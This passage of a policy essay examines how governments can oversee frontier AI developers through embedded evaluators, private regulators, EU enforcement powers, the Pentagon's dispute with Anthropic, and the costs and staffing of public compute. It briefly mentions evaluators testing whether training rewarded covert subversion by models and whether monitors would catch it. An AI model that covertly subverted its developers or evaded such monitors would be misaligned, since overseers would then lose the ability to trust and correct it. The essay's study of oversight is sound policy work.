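Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes them in detail.

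| Company | Evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with company hardware and office space | No access to customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for covert subversion | OpenAI must formally confirm what employees said, or Apollo must establish it independently, before Apollo can publish it |
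| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confined to that run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The fourth group at OpenAI is Transluce. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model gets a reward for success.

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI shows how embedded evaluators can test a developer's safety claims as well as observe its work. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them wrong. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. It will also publish which questions it could not answer.

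Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets selected material for a particular project. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what the two men promised. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval and can publicly dispute a redaction.

### What depends on the company's consent?

A company that invites evaluators can influence the result without editing their conclusions. OpenAI chose which week METR could examine, and Anthropic chose which evidence readers could see. Both companies also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting any who cause trouble.

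Employees may also become afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and evaluators learn a lot from such conversations.

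Evaluators also have ties to AI companies through staff and funding. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined the company. Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 to the organisation from which METR later split. Epoch AI built its FrontierMath test with money from OpenAI and did not make that clear at first. These ties don't prove bias, and government testers have them too. METR has been willing to criticise its hosts.

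Direct payment is more worrying. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first announced embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

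Even an independent evaluator can run out of hard enough tests. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Measuring longer horizons requires designing tasks that take experts days and paying experts to do them. A government could usefully fund this work, and most of the money would go on people rather than compute.

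### Can the law fix access?

Much of this is a problem of consent, which governments can make unnecessary. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it would often come too late to catch a dangerous ability in a new model. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of auditors, which can make it easier to see who is doing this work but doesn't ensure that they are competent.

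Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark go further with the private regulators mentioned earlier. Their scheme has three steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes, and checks their results.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.

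Competition is supposed to make private regulators inventive and efficient, and they can pay enough to attract engineers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version of this system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that opted in and met its private regulator's standards would get protection from some lawsuits. If the regulator did its job badly, the government could withdraw its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose that protection.

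The danger is that companies will pick the most lenient private regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere. The government has to notice when a private regulator is going easy on its customers. With AI, it may have no accident rate to look at, because the worst outcomes haven't happened yet, so it would have to inspect the regulator's tests. Bullock considers private regulation compatible with building up the state's own expertise, and private regulation seems unlikely to work without that expertise.

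Incident investigations may be a better place to start. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wants the law to require companies to report cases like the Hugging Face attack, which they now disclose voluntarily. With that requirement and the power to demand records, a public investigator could have asked OpenAI about what happened in May as well as July.

Someone in government would still have to decide whether the answers were good enough. Statistical training is enough for some of these judgments, as with Anthropic's survey. It is less likely to make an official suspect that an AI model has interpreted 1,300 transcripts too favorably. People tend to learn to suspect such errors by using a model for similar work and checking what it missed, which they can do with an ordinary customer account.

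## Does a government with its own compute negotiate better?

An official who can judge a company's answers still has to get the company to act on them. Clark expected in-house technical capacity to give governments leverage over developers. Whether owning compute does that depends on where leverage comes from, and there are at least four sources:

- Knowing whether the other side's claims are true. Compute helps with claims that an official can test by running or training a model, for example that a data filter would make a model worse at medicine. It doesn't help with claims about a company's budget, staff or training data.
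- Having an outside option. With its own chips, a government can run open-weight models, or keep running a closed model whose weights it already holds. Replacing a company's newest model would take a machine of frontier scale and people who can use it.
- Offering something the company wants. This might be classified knowledge about weapons, a government contract, electricity, or a good result from testers whom customers believe. Time on a public computer is rarely attractive, since the leading companies have much faster ones.
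- Legal force. A government gets this from a legislature, and no amount of compute will supply it.

### What is it worth to check a claim?

Suppose a company says that a new safeguard would cost it $100 million. The regulator knows that such safeguards cost either $20 million or $100 million, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She values the protection at $60 million and weighs the company's cost against it. She learns nothing from the company's statement, because a company that wanted to avoid the safeguard would say $100 million in both cases. The table shows the net benefit of each of her options.

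| Policy | If the true cost is $20m | If the true cost is $100m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insist | +$40m | −$40m | $0 |
| Never insist | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check, and insist only if the cost is $20m | +$40m | $0 | +$20m |

A reliable check is therefore worth $20 million, whoever does it. Her own engineers could do a pair of training runs, an accountant could examine the company's records, or a rival company that already uses the safeguard could tell her what it paid. If she trusts all three equally, she should use the cheapest.

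Real checkers make mistakes. If *q* is the chance that the checker is right, whichever cost is the true one, the check is worth $20 million × (2*q* − 1). That is $16 million if the checker is right 90% of the time, $10 million at 75%, and nothing at 50%. A government that experiments on mid-sized models may be right less often than an auditor who can read the company's own results from the full-sized model.

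A check is also worth less if the regulator can't trust the auditor. Suppose an auditor who wants the company's business next year reports a cost of $100 million half the time when the true cost is $20 million. His check is worth only $10 million. If all the available auditors are like him, the regulator should be willing to pay up to $10 million more for reliable checkers of her own. But government staff can also have a stake in the answer, as the weapons laboratories did in the test-ban talks.

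The check is worth most when the decision is close. If the regulator were already 90% sure that the safeguard was cheap, she would insist on it without checking and gain $32 million on average. A check would raise that to $36 million. If she valued the protection at $150 million, she would insist on the safeguard whatever it cost, so a check would be worth nothing.

All of this assumes that she can legally require the safeguard. If she can't, the company turns it down in both cases, and knowing the true cost doesn't help her unless she can persuade or embarrass the company. She might do better by offering something in return, such as a classified briefing that is worth $30 million to the company and costs her very little. The company should accept if the safeguard's true cost is $20 million and refuse if it is $100 million. It would then adopt the safeguard only when it was worth having,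 and she would need neither a check nor a law. However, a company with low costs might hold out for a better offer.

### Britain asks for early access

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies and governments agreed on testing before release. These promises left out most practical details. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were asking Britain which tests it planned, how long they would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

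By the end of 2024, AISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release as well. Nobody outside the talks can be sure what changed. AISI had hired people and built tests, so it could answer the companies' questions. Its American counterpart had also signed agreements with both companies in August, and a company already preparing a model for one government's testers had less reason to refuse another's.

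More public compute probably wouldn't have brought access sooner, because the companies' doubts were about procedure. The promise of a large computer may have helped indirectly, by making it easier for AISI to recruit good testers.

In its later agreements, Britain could offer AI companies a large customer as well as a tester. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for an Australian research centre, notes that Britain has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each committing the company to deploying AI within government. Merchant thinks that even these agreements only partly address the supply of AI for secure government work.

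They also couldn't protect Britain from a third party. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending everyone's access. AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in September was also mainly a problem between the British and American governments. A bigger computer in Bristol would not have helped in either case.

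### The European Union negotiates with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that the big developers got separate workshops with the drafters. The code came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

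Companies had the same duties under the Act whether or not they signed the code. Signing gave them a recognised way to show that they complied, and the Commission said that companies that didn't sign might face more requests for information. This made refusing unattractive, which is probably why most companies signed a code that several of them had criticised.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can send a developer a binding request for documents and information. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them for false or incomplete answers.

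Fines like these reduce how much checking a regulator has to do. In the example above, lying about the safeguard saves the company $20 million. If the company has a turnover of $50 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so lying pays only if the chance of being caught and fined is below about 1.3%. A more realistic fine might be a tenth of the maximum, which would raise that threshold to about 13%. The Commission can therefore leave most answers unchecked, as long as companies believe it could check any of them. If they think nobody at the Commission would understand the answers, the fines won't deter them much.

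A frontier computer probably wouldn't have changed the code, because the drafters' technical knowledge came from outside experts and many of the arguments were about time, paperwork and legal risk. Compute might help a little with enforcement, for instance if a company claimed that a safety measure would ruin its model. But the Commission can demand access to that company's model and send in experts, who would learn more from it than from a smaller model of their own. The Commission had held these powers for less than four months in late November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it uses them.

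### The Pentagon looks for another supplier

The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent test of an outside option, although it was not about safety rules. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the American military under contractual limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* describes two uses the company would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to allow "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to drop Anthropic, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential.

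The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply chain label, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

At that point the Pentagon's outside option was weak. Anthropic was the only AI provider in its classified cloud, and American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals*. But the Pentagon could find other suppliers fairly quickly. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake.

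Michael said that the change had gone well. But another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This was partly because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, had no API and didn't allow staff to build agents. An outside option can therefore be less useful to staff than a list of suppliers suggests.

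This dispute is the best argument for the publicly owned models that Sitaraman and Pascal recommend, because a model that the Pentagon had trained would come without a vendor's conditions. The American government has some of the necessary hardware, such as El Capitan, but the Pentagon would have had to start long before the dispute and then keep up with the companies. By contrast, it signed eight suppliers in about nine weeks. A second supplier, already cleared for the classified network, would have given it most of the same protection for far less money.

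The courts disagreed about the label. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports her finding that the Pentagon's risk assessment contained "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". People with hands-on experience might well have caught this error. Lin pointed out that Anthropic could also have corrected it in a meeting if the Pentagon had given it the chance. If the motive was retaliation, a better assessment might not have changed the decision.

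In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second supply chain risk designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Any government that buys its models has this weakness. An agency that holds the weights on its own machines can refuse an update, but its copy, which Merchant calls "a depreciating asset", then falls further behind with every new release.

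Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

Bargaining strength gets a government more of what its leaders want, which may or may not be good policy. With a stronger outside option, the Pentagon could have dropped the two limits sooner, but people who wanted those limits would not call that a better result. It is also hard to tell what the Pentagon conceded to its new suppliers. Senator Warren's office complains in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department has released no meaningful information about safeguards against misuse in those contracts.

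### An accord without a common auditor

Seven months after the break with Anthropic, the company's chief executive and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally enforceable, although it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

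The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

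Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will develop the standards in meetings with one another. If each company can choose its own auditor and tests, the results may be worth about as much as the dependent auditor's report in the example.

The American government already had more public compute than almost any other when it negotiated the accord. It also had a team of skilled testers at CAISI, who could have proposed a common method. At least one signatory was publicly asking for stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory tests of models above a compute threshold and for a government power to block a release. Either a public agency or private bodies that the government licenses and inspects could do the testing. He may think his company would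 find such rules easier to meet than its rivals would, but his support shows that industry resistance alone doesn't explain why the accord was so mild. The administration seems to have wanted a voluntary agreement, and more compute would not have changed that.

### Australia hears about a breach late

In June 2026 an OpenAI model breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until September. Because Australian officials didn't know about the breach before then, they couldn't ask, for example, for the logs of what the model had done or for a pause in the work that had led to the breach.

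Better monitoring of the portal might have detected the break-in, but a national AI supercomputer would not have. Officials might also have found the weakness before the intruders did by attacking their own websites with a good commercial model, as British civil servants did with theirs.

None of this would have made OpenAI speak up sooner in August. Australia would have needed to require reporting by a deadline, with a penalty for missing it. The EU's code asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, but those reports go to European authorities. A government with less legal power could ask for prompt warnings in a memorandum of understanding. Merchant reported in August that Australia had signed its first such agreement with an AI developer, Anthropic. Australia had no such agreement with OpenAI.

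### What can a country do if it can't match the frontier?

Merchant thinks Australia will depend on the United States for frontier AI whatever it does. Only the United States and China develop frontier models, and she rules out China for security reasons. She cites an estimate that developing frontier models would cost about US$500 billion. The most detailed Australian proposal for public "AI factories" would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years, which in her view would buy a model that lags behind the frontier. She thinks such a model would meet no strategic need, because it would be too weak to replace American models if the United States restricted access, and importing would be cheaper if it didn't.

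Many public services could get through a cut-off with a model some months behind the frontier. But they could download one for free, so this only weakly supports spending A$5 billion.

Her alternative is "managed dependence". Australia would stop taking access for granted and negotiate for the same models that Americans can use, and for reliable computing inside Australia for sensitive work. It would seek agreements with the American government, AI companies and data centre operators. To get good terms, it would invest in assets that the United States needs and can't easily replace or get elsewhere.

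| Asset | Australia's position | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Processed neodymium and praseodymium, used in magnets | About 68% of projected supply outside China in 2030 | Finishing planned projects on time |
| Processed gallium, used in chips | About 32% of projected supply outside China in 2028–29 | A second gallium project, which would raise the share to about 55% |
| Sites for data centres | US$16.5 billion in American commitments, against 36.2 in India and 18.1 in Japan | Hosting the training of frontier models as well as inference |
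| Testing skills | A$7.5 million a year for its AI safety institute, against A$132 million for AISI | Specialising in classified national-security tests |

Merchant doesn't want Australia to threaten to withhold any of this. She argues that a close ally's assets are valuable because the Americans can rely on them, and that a threat would destroy that value. She calls this approach "cooperative leverage". Each agreement would also make it more embarrassing for Washington to cut off a partner it had publicly praised.

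Under Merchant's plan, American companies would own the machines and Australia would provide the land, energy and security. Once a company has installed billions of dollars' worth of chips, it can't easily take them away, so a country might get more bargaining strength from hosting a company's machines than from owning a small computer. But Merchant acknowledges that the American government could still direct an American company to restrict what those machines do for Australians. She also wants access agreements in place before a crisis, because hosting a data centre doesn't by itself guarantee access to the models.

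The main doubt is whether leverage without a threat is strong enough. The June 2026 order made no exception for allies. Britain is in the same intelligence alliance as Australia, and its AISI has agreements with three leading developers, but Britain needed diplomacy to get access to the latest models. Being useful to Washington seems to help an ally get heard, but it didn't exempt Britain from the order. Washington can also tie a technology deal to unrelated negotiations. Merchant reports that the United States made its deal with Britain depend on progress in other trade talks, which allowed it to suspend the deal, and she wants Australia's deal kept separate from other talks.

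Timing is another weakness. The mineral shares are projections for 2028 to 2030 that assume every announced project opens on schedule and runs at full capacity. Data centres for training also take years to build. Testing is the one asset that Australia could improve soon. The country's signals-intelligence agency is already spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on a programme that includes offensive and defensive hacking, and Merchant argues that the agency's skills closely resemble those needed to test what models can do in a cyberattack. The Americans could get ordinary safety tests from AISI or private firms, but they have fewer sources of testers who hold the right clearances and know how China's hackers work.

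## What would it cost, and could governments keep the staff?

Hands-on access to AI could cost a government about $25 million a year for a small team that tests models on rented chips. A national machine the size of Isambard-AI costs several times as much, and a data centre near the frontier of 2026 could cost more than $8 billion.

### Three options and their prices

A team of 40 testers would be roughly as large as CAISI. At $1.33 to the pound, its yearly bill might look like this:

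1. Staff. In 2025 most AISI job adverts offered between £65,000 and £145,000. The middle of that range is about $140,000, and pensions, offices and security clearances might double it. At $300,000 each, 40 people cost $12 million.
2. Tokens. Giving one model five tries at AISI's 71 hacking exercises could use 17.75 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million, that is about $89,000. Sixty tests of this size would cost $5.3 million.
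3. Chips. Renting 256 H100s all year means paying for 2.24 million chip-hours. Lockwood (2024), in *How has life after leaving the Labs been going?*, gives a list price of about $60 an hour for a Microsoft server, which has eight H100s, so each chip costs $7.50 an hour. At a more realistic $3, the bill is $6.7 million.

The total is $24 million, a little less than NIST planned to spend on CAISI in 2027. It would be $34 million at list price, but Lockwood says in *Lessons learned from three years in cloud supercomputing* (2025) that no large-scale customer pays list price.

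The British government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI in 2023, or about $300 million. Spread over five years, that is $60 million a year. Running a 5-megawatt machine around the clock takes 43,800 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed £200 per megawatt-hour. Operators and repairs add another $8 million, bringing the total to $80 million a year, nearly as much as AISI's whole budget.

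If the machine's 5,448 chips never sat idle, each chip-hour would cost about $1.70. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, owning is cheaper if the machine is busy more than about 56% of the time. The 40 testers, with their 256 chips, would use less than 5% of it, so a government that bought one for them alone would waste most of its money.

Elon Musk's frontier data centre in Memphis has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its computers can draw 946 megawatts, and Epoch puts the capital cost at $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, while *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. At these rates, a 946-megawatt site could cost between $33 billion and $57 billion.

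It is also expensive to run. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn that a gigawatt site uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year and that its hardware loses six times that much in value. At 946 megawatts, electricity and depreciation would come to about $8.6 billion a year before staff costs.

| | Testing team | Machine like Isambard-AI | Cluster like Colossus 2 |
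|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | Almost none | $300 million | $36 billion |
| Yearly cost, including loss of value | $24 million | $80 million | $8.6 billion |
| Chips | 256, rented | 5,448 | Equivalent of 1.1 million H100s |
| Highest level of access it supports | 4 (open-weight models) | 5 (training mid-sized models) | 6 (training at the frontier) |

A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep paying for new clusters, because each one would soon fall behind. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a cluster that matched the record when a government ordered it would have about an eleventh of the record capacity if it opened two years later, and less than a hundredth if it opened four years later. Electricity shortages may well slow the trend. But ITPro's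 *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports a longer-run doubling time of nine months for AI supercomputers, and even at that rate a cluster that took four years to open would have only a fortieth of the record capacity.

### Lockwood's objection: money doesn't buy experts

Glenn Lockwood thinks staffing is a bigger problem than price. He designed systems at NERSC, a US Energy Department supercomputing centre, until he moved to Microsoft in 2022. His *A critique of the call for public AI* critiques in detail Sitaraman and Pascal's case for publicly owned data centres and models. He calls their assumption that government can simply hire the people it needs the "most egregious problem" with their paper. In his view, experts will keep leaving for industry until government offers competitive total pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

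His own move fits this. In *Life and leaving NERSC*, Lockwood (2022) says that money "wasn't really a factor" and that he left because of where he saw supercomputing going. His base salary at Microsoft was about the same as at the laboratory, but he also got bonuses, largely in shares that he would receive over several years and lose if he left. He says that someone who has spent a few years at a big technology company may have years' worth of salary tied up like this. A government that can match such a person's monthly pay would still have to persuade her to give up those shares.

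Lockwood also found that an executive at Microsoft could approve a project that would have gone through months of reviews at a laboratory. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, gives the example of Frontier, the first American exascale computer. The Energy Department asked for bids in 2018, and the machine entered the public rankings in June 2022. xAI and Nvidia took under three weeks to get an exascale machine from its first rack to its first job, not counting planning and work on the building.

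The head of the US nuclear weapons agency, Brandon Williams, has made the same complaint. GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* quotes him as saying that government can't keep up with "a five to seven year procurement cycle". He recommended cloud services while speaking at an event held by Amazon's cloud business, which works with his agency.

Even a large public machine would trail the industry's. Lockwood estimates that the Frontier supercomputer would need three to six months of uninterrupted work to train Llama 3.1, which took Meta 54 days, and its usual scientific work would have to wait. He calls it "not tractable" for the government to build its own frontier models to inspect for safety. He also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. A cluster like Colossus 2 would have lost about $870 million in value if it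 had sat idle for the whole 43-day government shutdown in 2025.

Lockwood had an interest in the matter because he worked for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing to governments. But he made some of the same points in 2025, the day after he left the company. He now works for VAST Data, which sells data storage for AI systems. He says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy, and he knows far more about running supercomputers than about testing models.

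Lockwood's evidence therefore counts most against a publicly owned machine like Colossus. It counts less against one like Isambard-AI, which went from first discussions to a full opening in two years, showing that public procurement doesn't have to be as slow as Frontier's. Lockwood doesn't object to public work on AI safety as such, and his notes list trustworthiness, safety and security among the parts of AI in which government has a unique interest. His point about hiring would still apply to a testing team.

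### Would government bid against everyone else?

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for free markets, raises a different objection in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a government building its own AI would have to compete with the best-financed companies in history for scarce chips and for equally scarce engineers, who are harder to replace. He expects politicians to fight over bringing the data centre to their districts or keeping it out, and the system to be obsolete before it is finished.

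He is arguing against a public chatbot that competes with ChatGPT, and his argument is much weaker against smaller projects. A government that built a cluster like Colossus 2 would become one of the world's largest buyers of chips, but the testing team's 256 chips are about 0.02% of what that one site contains. Hiring engineers is a more serious problem, because few people can test frontier models well. If a government hires ten of them from METR and Apollo, it weakens two outside evaluators it might otherwise have relied on.

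Nighohossian cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov as evidence that government can't build complicated technology, but Sitaraman and Pascal draw the opposite lesson. The failure can't settle the argument, because both the officials who managed the project and the contractors who built the site did their jobs badly.

### Who takes the jobs anyway?

The pay gap is large. AISI's top salary in those 2025 adverts was about $193,000, while Anthropic advertised American research engineering jobs at around $300,000 or more, excluding shares. The British civil service also struggles to hire technical people for less specialised work. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs in the previous year's recruitment campaigns went unfilled.

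Yet AISI roughly tripled its technical staff between 2024 and 2026, partly because it pays a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil-service salaries. It also offers work that is hard to find elsewhere. Its staff can test several companies' models before release, rather than just one company's as they would at OpenAI, and see their results go to ministers. Lockwood liked Microsoft partly because strangers had heard of the things he worked on, and strangers have also heard of the models that AISI tests.

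This growth shows that a government can attract testers for less than companies pay. It doesn't show how long they stay, because a body that loses 20 experienced people and hires 40 beginners also grows. Higher pay wouldn't have kept the CAISI director whom the White House removed after four days, and his removal probably discouraged others from applying.

Lockwood partly answers his own objection in his notes, where he suggests that governments "give up" on keeping people and plan for constant turnover. The Energy Department already does this with young researchers, who help prepare software for its new supercomputers and then often leave for industry. He also suggests sabbaticals and joint appointments. American law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, but not from AI companies, for two years, extendable to four.

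Short stays reduce the share of time a team spends on useful work. If a new tester needs six months to become useful, a team whose members stay for two years spends a quarter of its working time learning the job, while a team whose members stay for four years spends an eighth. But each newcomer brings recent experience, which matters because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A government probably needs both permanent staff who remember why last year's test failed and visitors who know how companies work now.

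### Renting instead of owning

A government can avoid slow procurement by renting a whole machine. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, did so with a $1.56 billion contract for a Microsoft supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *NERSC's Glenn Lockwood joins Microsoft*.

Renting costs more for steady work. Lockwood explains that a cloud data centre has backup generators and an extra network that scientific computing hardly needs, and that customers usually pay for them even if they don't use them. He recalls an AI company that paid about as much to rent a large cluster exclusively for a year as the Energy Department had paid to buy a similar one with three years of maintenance. He doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the figures.

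The cloud companies may not want the business either. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2024 that it was turning away customers who only wanted to rent chips for training, because it needed the chips for inference. A team that needs 256 chips can rent them from smaller providers, but a government that wants 5,000 for several years may find it cheaper and more secure to own them.

### The case for public infrastructure rests mostly on other benefits

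Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary system of private regulators, also wants the government to own computers. In Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, he argues that the leading companies have left university researchers behind and publish less and less, so the public may not learn how AI models work or how to control them. He supports the full National AI Research Resource and thinks renting costs significantly more than owning in the long run. The calculations for Isambard-AI support his claim about cost, as long as researchers keep the machine busy.

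Ball would rather have the government build things than tell developers what to do. The computers he proposes would mainly serve researchers, and officials would benefit indirectly from published research and a larger supply of people with the right skills. He makes a reasonable case for public compute, but he doesn't argue that officials need it to write rules.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), which calls for a government programme to develop models that anyone could build on. They distrust the technology companies and want models whose developers are accountable to voters on matters such as privacy and the use of unlicensed data. They accept that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but think wider access would be worth it.

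One of their points does bear on policy. They reject licensing a company's model, which would be cheaper, because it would not show the public in detail how the company trained it. A public model would only show how it was itself trained, which may differ from a company's methods. When they wrote, a training run cost more than $100 million. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 two years later cost nearly five times that. Lockwood replied to a similar proposal by Schneier that it would be fine in an ideal world but that practical hurdles make it untenable.

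### Buying from the companies it oversees

All three options send public money to companies that the government may want to regulate. Isambard-AI and Colossus 2 both run on Nvidia's chips. The big cloud providers have a more direct interest in the models under test, since Google makes its own, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic.

Davies and Vipra find that vouchers for commercial cloud services may subsidise the dominant companies without reducing the country's reliance on them. Public ownership gives a government more control over who uses a machine, but it can still entrench a monopoly if everyone has to buy chips from the same supplier. They recommend protecting decisions about public compute from industry lobbying and considering conditions on who gets to use it.

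Buying from a company gives a government little influence over it. Lockwood doubts that a development contract worth $1 million a year can change what a company with $250 billion in revenue builds. A testing team's $7 million chip bill wouldn't give it much influence over Microsoft either, but the team can switch providers fairly easily, so Microsoft has little power over the team. A government that owned a cluster the size of Colossus would be in a weaker position, because it would need Nvidia's newest chips every couple of years to keep up. Its officials might then hesitate to confront Nvidia.

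### Staff who come from the companies, or leave for them

Testers who come from AI companies know things outsiders don't, such as which safety tests the staff took seriously. They may also still own shares in a former employer. American law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a tester with Anthropic shares would have to sell them or avoid working on Anthropic's models. In a small team, the second option could exclude the person who knows those models best.

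People also move from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. In October that year Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister obtained Britain's first promises of early access, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to charity, and the government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby ministers for the companies until two years after he left office.

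Officials may go easy on a company that might hire them. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left to defend companies against it had generally been tougher while there, perhaps to show off their skill.

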